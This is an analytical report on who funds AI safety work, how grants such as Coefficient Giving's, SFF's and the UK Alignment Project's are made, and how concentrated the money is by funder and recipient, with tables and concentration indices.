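# How AI safety funding is distributed, and whether stated priorities change it

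## Who funds AI safety and how a grant is made

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or systems that pursue aims their makers never intended. People in the field study how AI models behave, test them for dangerous abilities, draft policy and train newcomers. Many work at nonprofits and universities that have little to sell, so they depend on grants. A few very rich donors supply most of that money. Governments and, more recently, AI companies also contribute.

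AI safety funding here means money that a donor, company or government gives to someone else for the work. It does not include what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind spend on their own safety teams. Outsiders can't apply for that money, and the companies publish no list of payments, so any estimate has to start from guesses about headcount and salaries. A company's grants to outside researchers do count. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million with several philanthropists in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

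### Whose money it is, and who picks the recipients

A funder is the person or organization that provides the money, while a grantmaker investigates and recommends grants, often using someone else's money. In AI safety, the funder and the grantmaker are usually different people.

The largest source of AI safety funding by far is the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give mostly through their foundation, Good Ventures, and through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which a donor proposes gifts. Forbes India reported that almost all of their grants are recommended by Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient is not independent of the couple, since Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs its grant investigators and Moskovitz sits on that board, according to Coefficient's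 *Our Structure*. Coefficient also advises other donors, but Muehlhauser (2026) still called Good Ventures the "primary funding partner" in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organised grant rounds since 2019 for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field, puts Moskovitz's share of that year's main round at $29.03 million and Tallinn's at $34.10 million. Two of the field's best-known grantmakers now draw on Moskovitz's fortune, so counting grantmakers overstates the number of independent funding sources.

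According to Manifund, several of the other funders advise donors who do not want to hire their own staff, or pool those donors' money. Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises major donors but also runs a few funds, including a Frontier AI Fund. Astralis Foundation, a British not-for-profit with a Swedish sister organization, pools money from more than a dozen donors, largely for work in Asia and Europe. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) also pools donors' money, which it uses to fill urgent gaps. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, started it in 2023, and it has about one full-time employee. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, makes both grants and investments. Its AI interests are misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation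 between them.

Schmidt Sciences distributes money from Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It mostly supports academics, and safety is a minor part of its AI portfolio. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has promised grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. As of 1 November 2026, it had not published a list of those grants or a way to apply for one.

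Manifund and BlueDot Impact handle smaller sums. Manifund runs a website where anyone can publicly post a project that needs funding, and it gives budgets to "regrantors", individuals who each decide alone which grants to make. BlueDot began as a training organisation and started making fast grants on a large scale in 2026. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, and in September 2026 transferred to it a grant programme for people changing careers, along with money to support it. BlueDot therefore both receives and makes grants. Passing money on in this way is called regranting, and it makes it easy to count the same dollar twice.

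Britain has gone further than any other government in making grants for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Its AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million that includes £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund made its first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Renaissance Philanthropy administers OpenAI's contribution, while the institute selects the projects. OpenAI told Business Today, in *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, that its money has no influence on the selection. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds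 university-led work on understanding and controlling AI.

### From first contact to renewal

More AI safety money passes through Coefficient Giving than through any other grantmaker. Its staff find most recipients themselves and only occasionally open a call for proposals, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. They also identify gaps in the field, describe organisations that would fill them and look for people to found those organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is a public appeal for such founders. BlueDot offers some of the people it funds an introduction to Coefficient or Longview.

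Whoever chooses the topics for a call for proposals, or the people to contact, strongly influences who gets the money. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, due 25 January 2026, invited bids from anywhere in the world, typically for $200,000 to $2 million a year. Muehlhauser explained that Coefficient then closed the call to free staff time for creating new groups. Applicants whom nobody at Coefficient knew therefore lost one way to seek funding.

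After a first conversation, the investigator writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague, who can end the process at that point. Coefficient calls this the "strong interest" stage. Staff often skip it for a renewal of about the same size or for a proposal that came through an open call. Some senior staff also have a small pool of money for "discretionary" grants, which they can recommend without the standard approval.

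The investigation itself usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year grants take four to six months. The investigator asks what the applicant would do with grants of different sizes, so one person's judgement influences the size of the grant as well as whether it is made. If the case looks good, the investigator sends a longer write-up to a manager and senior leadership. They decide within a week or two, and sometimes ask for the plan to be narrowed or expanded first.

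Coefficient Giving has since shortened this process. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work wrote that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Because fewer people can now reject a grant, the decision depends more on the main investigator.

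The funder must then approve the grant. The company that employs Coefficient's investigators generally does not pay grants itself but recommends them to the Good Ventures Foundation, an affiliated charity or a donor-advised fund, which makes legal checks and may refuse. Coefficient Giving reports that over 99.5% of the grants that reached this stage received money, and that in most of the exceptions the recipient had asked to cancel or postpone.

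That figure shows that funders almost never overrule a final recommendation, but it doesn't count the grants they ruled out at the beginning. An investigator who knows the donors' wishes will not spend three months on a grant they would turn down. Tuna and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, meet every week, according to Forbes India. Open Philanthropy stated outright in an early post on its site that Good Ventures made the final call, and that staff who disagreed might try other donors.

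In 2024 the median wait for payment after approval was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 days for a university outside the United States. Coefficient asks for no written report by default. For most grants, the investigator checks in periodically, commonly every six months. Where the law does require a report, it may not affect the next grant. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, Coefficient advises recipients to spend as little time as possible on the reports that one donor-advised fund requires, because Coefficient typically never sees them and does not use them in deciding on renewals.

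As a grant nears its end, grantmakers investigate again to decide whether to renew it, paying more attention to what the recipient has achieved. The amount can change a great deal at renewal. In 2026, Coefficient's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. This was more than double Coefficient's support over the previous four years.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does nearly all of this differently. An applicant usually first needs a "Speculation Grant" from one of about 40 Speculators, each chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser and given a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. The grant provides money quickly and guarantees a place in the next round. SFF reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, though this is not the share of all applicants who get one. An evaluator can also add an application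 directly, but this is rare.

SFF works with its funders to invite the evaluators for the round itself, who are called Recommenders. In a method called the S-process, each Recommender specifies a curve for each application, showing how much a further dollar would be worth at every level of funding. A further dollar might be worth a lot up to $50,000, for example, and nothing beyond $500,000. The funder specifies similar curves for how much he wants to defer to each Recommender. The participants debate and revise their curves, and software uses them to calculate the grant amounts. In 2025 the funder could still make final adjustments.

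An applicant doesn't need support from a majority of the evaluators, called Recommenders, so one enthusiastic group of them can be enough to get it funded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits, was recommended for $1,607,000 in the 2025 round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) attributes $1,561,000 of that to three Recommenders on one track, $46,000 to the six on the main track, and nothing to the remaining three.

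SFF can withdraw a recommendation after publishing it, as it did on 3 October 2026, three days after the announcement, because of the recipient's public statements. The chief executive of the company that runs the process acknowledged that some applications evaluators had recommended in 2026 never went forward. SFF has no renewal process, so a past recipient has to apply again, wait six to eight months for a round to finish and probably face different Recommenders. But a Manifund regrantor decides independently, and the money can go out in days.

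### Money promised, money paid and money with strings

A commitment is money promised in an approved grant, possibly over several years, while a disbursement is money paid out. For example, by late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes, approved agreements for over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund cites. Coefficient's headline totals for AI safety are also commitments, so a three-year grant can inflate a single year's figure.

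SFF uses the word "recommended", which is looser still. It announced $34.33 million for its 2025 round, of which it had already distributed $6.15 million through Speculation Grants. Another $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which SFF's funder pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. All but $215,000 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1.6 million was in matching pledges. Coefficient uses "formally committed" differently in its grant paperwork, where it means money that the *recipient* has spent or has signed a contract to spend.

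A recipient may spend a general support grant on any of its work. An earmarked or restricted grant pays for a named project or purpose, and a recipient that has not spent it all by the end date must return the rest to Coefficient or ask for an extension. Many entries in SFF's 2025 list read "general support of" a particular project, with the money going to a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives funds for people who have no charity of their own. The project's team can presumably spend such a grant as it likes, but the grant is earmarked for the sponsor, which can use it only for that project.

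### From the first grants to 2026

Around 2015, Moskovitz and Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Open Philanthropy began making AI grants the same year, when it was still a joint project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). That year, Good Ventures gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit.

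Other funders gave small sums for some time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed about $2 million in its first round, at the end of 2019, and about $20 million in a single round by 2023, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The FTX Future Fund added tens of millions in 2022 before its backer went bankrupt that November. Manifund, AISTOF and the companies' AI Safety Fund all started in 2023.

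In August of that year, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. In July 2026 Coefficient announced $160 million for Resolution, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) uses this example to raise money, so it is a hand-picked success, but the two sums show how the scale of funding has changed. Coefficient's yearly commitments to technical safety, security and training were in the low hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024 and 2025 and are expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made small grants since 2017, closed in August 2026.

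Much of the next round of AI safety funding depends on the stock market. On 4 September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the coming wave of donations was waiting for two AI companies to go public. Anthropic had done so by 26 November, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are heavily exposed to AI, like those of the AI companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation. If he is right, a crash in the value of AI companies would hit most of the large funders at the same time.

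## Collecting the grant records and measuring concentration

No official register of AI safety grants exists, so anyone measuring how much of the money comes from one fortune, or goes to a few organisations, has to build a list from funders' web pages, tax returns and recipients' announcements. Choices made in building the list can change the resulting shares by ten percentage points or more. The steps, in order, are to choose the sources, remove money that appears twice, set a rule for dates, merge recipients listed under several names, and mark every figure that is an estimate.

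### Building the list

A funder's own itemised list is the best place to start. Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, for instance, gives the recipient, topic, month of award and exact amount of each grant, and anyone can download it. In the United States, a nonprofit's annual tax return, Form 990, also lists the grants it made, which helps when a funder publishes little on its website. Some funders offer only a total. The $60 million usually cited for Longview in 2025 comes from a staff member's post, and AISTOF itemises only the grants it makes through its account on Manifund's website.

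Manifund has already collected many of the grant records in its Trace database. At its launch in August 2026, Trace covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding and about 4,500 grants. By 1 November, according to Manifund, it covered $3.5 billion, more than 4,900 grants and more than 800 funders. The 25% rise in under three months doesn't measure growth in giving, because the total combines new grants with newly found old grants and new guesses. The date of the oldest grant moved from 2003 to 2007, so the maintainers evidently also remove or redate records.

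On the page that explains Trace's data, Manifund (2026) lists 25 sources, two of which are still only planned. They include the grant lists of Coefficient Giving, SFF, BlueDot and Schmidt Sciences, an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's site, tax returns, and the UK AI Security Institute. Some records come from an older donations site run by Vipul Naik, who asked Manifund to warn users that nobody has fully vetted his data. AI assigned most of the cause tags, which determine whether a grant counts as AI safety, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. For funders that don't report their donations, Trace holds a lump sum that Manifund describes as a best guess. In an extreme case, Trace lists $47 million in lifetime giving for AISTOF but itemises only 9% of it. Records like this can be used to measure concentration among funders but not among recipients.

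A few very large grants make up most of the money, so checking the tags on the largest hundred by hand would probably remove most of the error in dollars. Labels that people assigned need the same check. Good Ventures files its $25.6 million grant to BlueDot and nearly $1 million for ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps under "Global Catastrophic Risks", so filtering the database on "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" misses both.

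Combining sources creates duplicate records of the same grant, which may differ slightly in date or name a fiscal sponsor instead of the project. Trace draws on both SFF's recommendations and Jaan Tallinn's own list of donations, and on both the Future of Life Institute's website and its tax return. Matching on recipient, amount and approximate date catches most duplicates.

Regranting is harder to handle, because the records of the first gift and the onward grants are both genuine. Counting only the first gift shows who supplies the money, while counting the onward grants and whatever the intermediary spends itself shows who ends up with it. BlueDot's chief executive says it has raised $71 million in total, so an outsider can only guess which of its grants came out of Coefficient's money.

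Manifund warns that its table of funders counts some money twice, but thinks the overall picture is still accurate. That seems right, since removing BlueDot's whole row, AISTOF's grants through Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund's contribution to another grant round lowers the 2026 total of $1.85 billion by only about $16 million.

A multi-year grant can be counted in the year it was awarded or spread over its term. In September 2025 Coefficient recommended $28.675 million over three years for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches how to make AI systems trustworthy, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. Dating the grant by its award puts all of it in 2025, while spreading it evenly puts about $9.6 million in each of three years. Award dates suit questions about funders' decisions, while spreading comes closer to what recipients have to spend each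 year. However, many lists leave out how long a grant runs. The Good Ventures database, for example, shows the BlueDot grant as a single sum in June 2025, though it covers three years. Award dates are therefore the practical default, with a separate calculation that spreads the largest grants whose length is known.

The same recipient can also appear under different names. SFF's 2025 list has an entry for PIBBSS, a research organisation, with the money going to a charity called Principles of Intelligence, which is PIBBSS's newer name. GovAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI are also one recipient. The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund are legally separate, but their grants should be added together when measuring how much money depends on one leadership. Timaeus and Resolution were independent groups until Timaeus joined Resolution, so they should be counted separately before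 that date. Matching on names alone can also combine unrelated groups. Good Ventures made research grants to a group called Meridian in June 2025. The Meridian Institute, which administered the AI companies' joint fund and appears to be unrelated, announced its closure that same month.

Last, each figure needs a label showing whether it comes from an itemised record, a funder's statement or someone's guess, and the date the compiler read it. Two snapshots of the Good Ventures database show why the date matters. The smaller one, with 2,259 grants, lists two under the AI heading for June 2025, worth $2.8 million. The larger one, with 2,289 grants, lists at least 13 for the same month, worth at least $29.2 million. Someone using the smaller snapshot would have wrongly reported a collapse in AI funding, because Good Ventures had not yet posted the other grants, which included $10.9 million for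 OpenMined and $8.3 million for the Center for a New American Security.

Older records have gaps too. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database is missing about 123 grants out of 823, and the missing grants are worth $4.9 million. BlueDot's browsable list of small grants has 851 entries, although the headline count is 1,181.

### One year's giving, three totals

Coefficient Giving's 2025 total is $324.3 million, $351 million or $409 million, depending on what one counts. The 189 grants on the public list of its Navigating Transformative AI Fund add up to $324.3 million. Adding $85.0 million from the 43 grants of its GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund gives the $409 million that Manifund uses, though some of that extra money presumably supports work on other risks. Coefficient itself reports $351 million in commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training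 people and growing the field). That description appears to leave out AI policy, which the public list includes.

Manifund treats the gap between $351 million and $324.3 million as a sign that the public list is incomplete. The gap is inconclusive, because Coefficient may have paid for some fieldbuilding out of the GCR fund, as it probably did with BlueDot. Manifund also saw the GCR fund's 2025 total fall from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks, as Coefficient redated or reclassified grants.

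The evidence of missing grants is much stronger for 2026. On 1 November the two funds' public lists showed $286.9 million for the year so far, but Coefficient says it committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund names three grants that Coefficient has announced but not listed: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research (a technical safety lab), and $10 million for Tsimerman's institute. Together they are worth about as much as all 75 grants on the main AI fund's list. Relying on the list would put Coefficient at about 25% of the year's expected funding, when the better estimate is over half. It would also make Coefficient's money look more evenly spread among recipients than it is, because the list omits the largest grant.

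### Three measures

The simplest measure is the top-k share. Turn each party's money into a share of the total, put the shares in order from largest to smallest, and add up the first k of them:

C_k = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k

If three funders give $60 million, $30 million and $10 million, the top-1 share is 60% and the top-2 share is 90%. These shares are easy to understand, but they don't show how the money is divided within the top group or among the funders below it.

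The Herfindahl-Hirschman index uses every share, squaring each one before adding:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_n²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared funding shares. For three funders that give 60%, 30% and 10% of the money, it is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. The index ranges from 1/n, when all n funders give the same amount, to 1, when one funder gives everything. Its reciprocal is the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration, which here is 1/0.46, or about 2.2. Because squaring gives large shares most of the weight, errors in small shares barely change the index.

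The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole list. Put the amounts in order from smallest to largest, x₁ to x_n, and multiply each by its rank:

G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·x_n) / [n(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_n)] − (n + 1)/n

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all the amounts are equal and approaches 1 when one party in a long list has nearly everything. The three funders score 0.33. The measure's weakness is that it depends on who is on the list. Adding a funder that gave nothing raises the Gini but doesn't change the other two measures.

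### Who supplies the money

Manifund's table of 1 November 2026 covers 13 funders and grantmakers, including two not mentioned earlier in this report. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, is a grant round modelled on SFF's S-process. The GTR AI Safety Fund distributes €50 million that the German investor Jan Beckers has promised over three to seven years. The shares below are calculated from Manifund's dollar figures.

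| Funder or grantmaker | 2025 ($m) | Share | Expected 2026 ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
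| AISTOF | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | 566.2 | 100% | 1,852 | 100% |

For 2025 the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.54, equivalent to fewer than two equal funders. Coefficient's squared share accounts for 0.52 of that, and the other funders' squared shares add up to 0.02. For 2026 the index is 0.33, equivalent to about three equal funders. The Gini coefficient barely changes, from 0.71 for the eight funders with a figure above zero in 2025 to 0.70 for the 13 in 2026. But entering the other five at zero for 2025 would raise that year's Gini to 0.82, even though the amounts given would be the same. The Gini is of little use for measuring concentration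 among funders when the list is this short and it is unclear which funders belong on it.

The 2025 result changes only modestly with different figures for Coefficient. Using $324.3 million lowers its share to 67% and the index to 0.48, while using $351 million gives 69% and 0.50. Gaps in the table also somewhat inflate Coefficient's share. Astralis has no entry for 2025, though it says it raised and distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If $20 million of that fell in 2025, Coefficient's share would drop from 72% to 70%. The table also leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which made $7.1 million in grants that year.

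Coefficient's share may not really have fallen from 72% to 54%, because the 2025 column consists mostly of grants that funders had reported and the 2026 column mostly of intentions. Manifund based its $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation on a June statement that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, with more to come. Leaving out the $250 million, which the foundation has yet to itemise, raises Coefficient's share to 62% and the index to 0.42.

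Longview's $200 million is also uncertain. It was a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down, and Longview later said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025, when it directed over $75 million across all its causes. Coefficient's share is 68% if the OpenAI Foundation is excluded and Longview directs $75 million again. The two uncertain figures therefore account for about three-quarters of the apparent fall in Coefficient's share.

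Coefficient's billion needs the same scrutiny as the other funders' figures, because it is also a forecast, and it counts commitments rather than payments. As an illustration, if every Coefficient grant in 2025 and 2026 ran for two years and everyone else's ran for one, spreading the money over those terms would give Coefficient about $705 million for 2026, or 45% of the total. The true adjustment is probably smaller, because other funders also make multi-year grants, but a fast-growing funder that promises money years ahead will always look larger by award date than by what recipients receive that year.

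Grouping by ultimate donor changes the result again. Besides his $29.03 million in SFF's 2026 main round, Moskovitz was expected to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Moving both sums to Coefficient's row and counting that whole row as money from Moskovitz and Tuna brings the couple's share to 56% and the index to 0.35. Tallinn's share hardly changes, at about 2% of the total, because he loses Moskovitz's half of the SFF row but gains the $10 million he conditionally offered to Lightcone Commons.

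But Coefficient also has other donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million in 2025, roughly a fifth of what Coefficient directed across all causes. If the same fraction held for AI safety in 2026, the couple's share would be about 45%. Coefficient hasn't said whether it does, and the outside money may have gone mainly to other causes, such as global health.

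| Treatment of the expected 2026 figures | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Manifund lists them | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Without the OpenAI Foundation, and with Longview at $75m | 68% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| By ultimate donor, all of Coefficient's money from Moskovitz and Tuna | 56% | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| The same, without the OpenAI Foundation | 65% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
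| By ultimate donor, a fifth of Coefficient's money from others | 45% | about 0.25 | about 4 |

Nobody outside Longview and Astralis can trace their pooled money to particular donors. If the $300 million in their two rows came from hundreds of small donors, the index would fall by only about 0.015, because the largest share accounts for almost all of the index. The missing donor information would matter if one of their donors already appeared elsewhere in the table.

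### Who receives it

Measuring how concentrated funding is among recipients requires a list of every grant and its amount, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes. Its 2025 list has 88 recommendations totaling $34.33 million. The largest five went to the AI Futures Project ($2.04 million), the AI Policy Institute ($1.64 million), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ($1.61 million), SecureDNA ($1.5 million) and Lightcone Infrastructure ($1.31 million).

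Those five received 23.6% of the money, and the top ten received 37.7%. The median recommendation is $240,500, well below the mean of about $390,000, because a few grants are much larger than the rest. The Gini coefficient is 0.51. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.023, the same as if about 43 recipients had received equal amounts. By any of these measures, SFF's recipients are far less concentrated than the field's funders.

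The figures depend on what counts as a recipient, because several projects on the list share a fiscal sponsor. Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, receives its own grant and those of four other projects. Grouping by receiving charity instead of by project raises the top-5 share from 23.6% to 30.5%. Grouping by project is better for counting how many separate teams get support, while grouping by charity shows how much of the money would be held up if one sponsor had problems.

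Which recipients rank in the top five also depends on whether conditional money counts. SFF's list attaches $8.83 million of its matching pledges to named recipients. Without those pledges, the top-5 share is 25.4%, close to the original figure, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose money was mostly pledges, drops out of the top five, and RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center enters it with $1 million.

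Some smaller details of the list can cause errors when compiling the records. The Secure AI Project has a recommendation of $383,000, but it had already won a Speculation Grant of $520,000, and under SFF's rules the larger amount applies. Some entries are for causes other than AI safety. Manifund counts the round as AI safety, but one of the round's five largest grants is for SecureDNA, a biosecurity project that works on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

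SFF's result doesn't generalize to the whole field because Coefficient's grants are much larger. Coefficient's 2025 grant to FAR.AI alone equaled 84% of SFF's entire round. FAR.AI ranks ninth on SFF's list, with $919,000, and received about 31 times as much from Coefficient. Ranking recipients across the field would require adding up each one's grants from every funder, and the result would mostly reflect Coefficient's choices.

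A full calculation for Coefficient would require all 232 of its 2025 grants, but four of them give a minimum for the top-4 share. Those to FAR.AI, BlueDot, OpenMined and the Center for a New American Security total $73.6 million, or 18% of the $409 million, so the true share is at least that high. Resolution, Redwood and Epoch AI have announced 2026 grants totaling at least $298 million, close to 30% of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit, though the grants to Redwood and Epoch cover more than one year.

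BlueDot's grants are much smaller. Its 1,276 grants totalled $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, and the Resolution grant alone is more than 17 times that total. Most of BlueDot's grants are "rapid grants", which average about $3,000. Another 95 went to people changing careers and average about $59,000. BlueDot's mean grant is about $7,200, compared with $1.8 million for Coefficient in 2025.

Adding many small grants can move the three measures in different directions. Combining BlueDot's 1,276 grants with SFF's 88 would lower the top-5 share from 23.6% to 18.6% and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from 0.023 to 0.015, which indicates less concentration, but it would raise the Gini coefficient from 0.51 to at least 0.75, which indicates more inequality. Both results are correct, because the combined data include more than a thousand extra people, nearly all of whom received very little. A claim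 that small-grant programmes have "spread" the funding should therefore include the amount of money involved as well as the number of grants.

### A comparison with science funding

The broadest figures for comparison come from science in the United States. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) uses over 3.6 million tax forms from 2010 to 2019 to trace 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, involving universities and research institutions. In its data, the top 200 recipients took about a third of the philanthropic money, while 200 organisations received 80% of the grants from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, the main federal funders of research.

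Private donors had therefore spread their money over more institutions than the government had. But Shekhtman and colleagues found that the dollar amounts were distributed in nearly the same way, with a small number of recipients getting most of the money in each case. The contrast at the 200 mark shouldn't carry much weight by itself.

The top 200 philanthropic funders gave 66% of the money. In AI safety, Coefficient alone gave about the same share in 2025. The Gates Foundation, described in the study as exceptional in scale, gave more than $6.5 billion over the decade, or about 3% of the $208 billion.

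The raw comparison unfairly makes AI safety funding look highly concentrated, because the field is so small. About 13,000 organisations received philanthropic money for science. SFF's whole list has 88 entries, so its "top 200" would have 100% of the money however evenly SFF divided it. Using the same percentage of recipients doesn't make the comparison fair either. Two hundred recipients are about 1.5% of 13,000, but 1.5% of 88 is roughly one grant, which had 5.9% of SFF's money. SFF's list therefore looks completely concentrated with a cut-off of 200 recipients and remarkably even with a cut-off of 1.5%.

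The units also differ. The science data count a university as one recipient, even though it contains many departments and research groups that raise their own money, while a comparable AI safety team often appears as its own organisation. The science figures also cover ten years and every discipline, so a donor who dominates one narrow subject barely affects the total. A fairer comparison would use one young field that receives a few hundred million dollars a year, perhaps research on a rare disease, where a single foundation might well supply most of the money. Shekhtman and colleagues don't break their results down that way.

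One can at least remove the part of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index that comes purely from having few funders. With 13 equal funders the index would be 1/13, or 0.077, so the adjusted index is

H* = (H − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

This measure is 0 when funders all give the same amount, however many there are, and 1 when a single funder gives everything. For 2026 it is 0.27, compared with 0.33 before adjusting for the number of funders. For 2025, with eight funders, it is 0.48, compared with 0.54 before the adjustment. The small number of funders therefore explains only a little of the concentration, and most of it comes from the size of one grantmaker's budget.

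## How government grant programmes distribute their money

A government grant programme usually announces a budget, publishes its rules and then chooses among the applicants. Coefficient Giving's staff instead mostly look for recipients themselves and set the size of each grant case by case. The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how strongly published rules affect who can get money and how much they get.

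### What the rules allow

AISI opened the first round on 30 July 2025 and closed it on 10 September. *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's official call, accepted applications from academic institutions that could apply to their own country's main research funder, registered nonprofits, and companies, which faced additional terms. Project leads needed an employment contract with one of these organisations for the length of the grant, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). This kept most PhD students from leading a project, though they could work on one. Independent researchers could apply, and AISI would usually pair them with an organisation to hold the grant.

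Applicants could ask for £50,000 to £1 million, although the funders said they might consider more. The grants are earmarked for a project's staff, materials, travel and overheads, and cannot be spent on lobbying, training or equipment mainly for use after the project ends. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on its milestones. This favours established institutions, even though new ones are eligible, because a university can easily wait for the money while a new nonprofit with no reserves may struggle to pay its first salaries.

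Under British subsidy law, an organisation that sells goods or services on a market may also be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 of a certain kind of public support in three financial years. Instead of a grant, companies can get investment from the private backers in exchange for shares.

UK AISI judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether the results would be useful in practice) and the team's capacity, and an application had to pass on all five. AISI researchers called Research Sponsors read the short first-stage applications, then spent three or four weeks helping each shortlisted applicant improve a full proposal. A separate panel assessed the proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. Sponsors couldn't sit on the panel because AISI didn't want people judging proposals they had helped write. At Coefficient, by contrast, the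 investigator who works with the applicant also recommends the grant.

### Where the first 60 grants went

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5% succeeded. Its own staff rejected about 700 applications in a first stage scheduled to take roughly a week, while the panel and the board rejected 41. Independent review, a common reason for trusting public grants, therefore accounted for less than 6% of the rejections. As at Coefficient, most of the selection happened early, and unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback.

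Applications came from 42 countries, and the 60 funded projects are in eight. This drop is hard to interpret without knowing how many applications came from each country. If 30 of the countries had only one or two applications each, a 7.5% success rate would leave most of them without a funded project, even if the process were fair.

AISI and two research institutes have publicly identified eight of the projects. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect more easily. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI, and two Stanford researchers are trying to make the training of AI models more predictable. In Germany, the ELLIS Institute (2026) received two years of support for five researchers who study whether AI models can tell when they are being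 tested. Amii (2026) reported that the other four projects are Canadian, two at Amii itself in Alberta and two at the Vector Institute in Toronto. Seven of the eight are at universities or research institutes closely tied to them. Because these projects were selected for publicity, they don't show the universities' share of the whole fund, but they are consistent with what one would expect from the rules.

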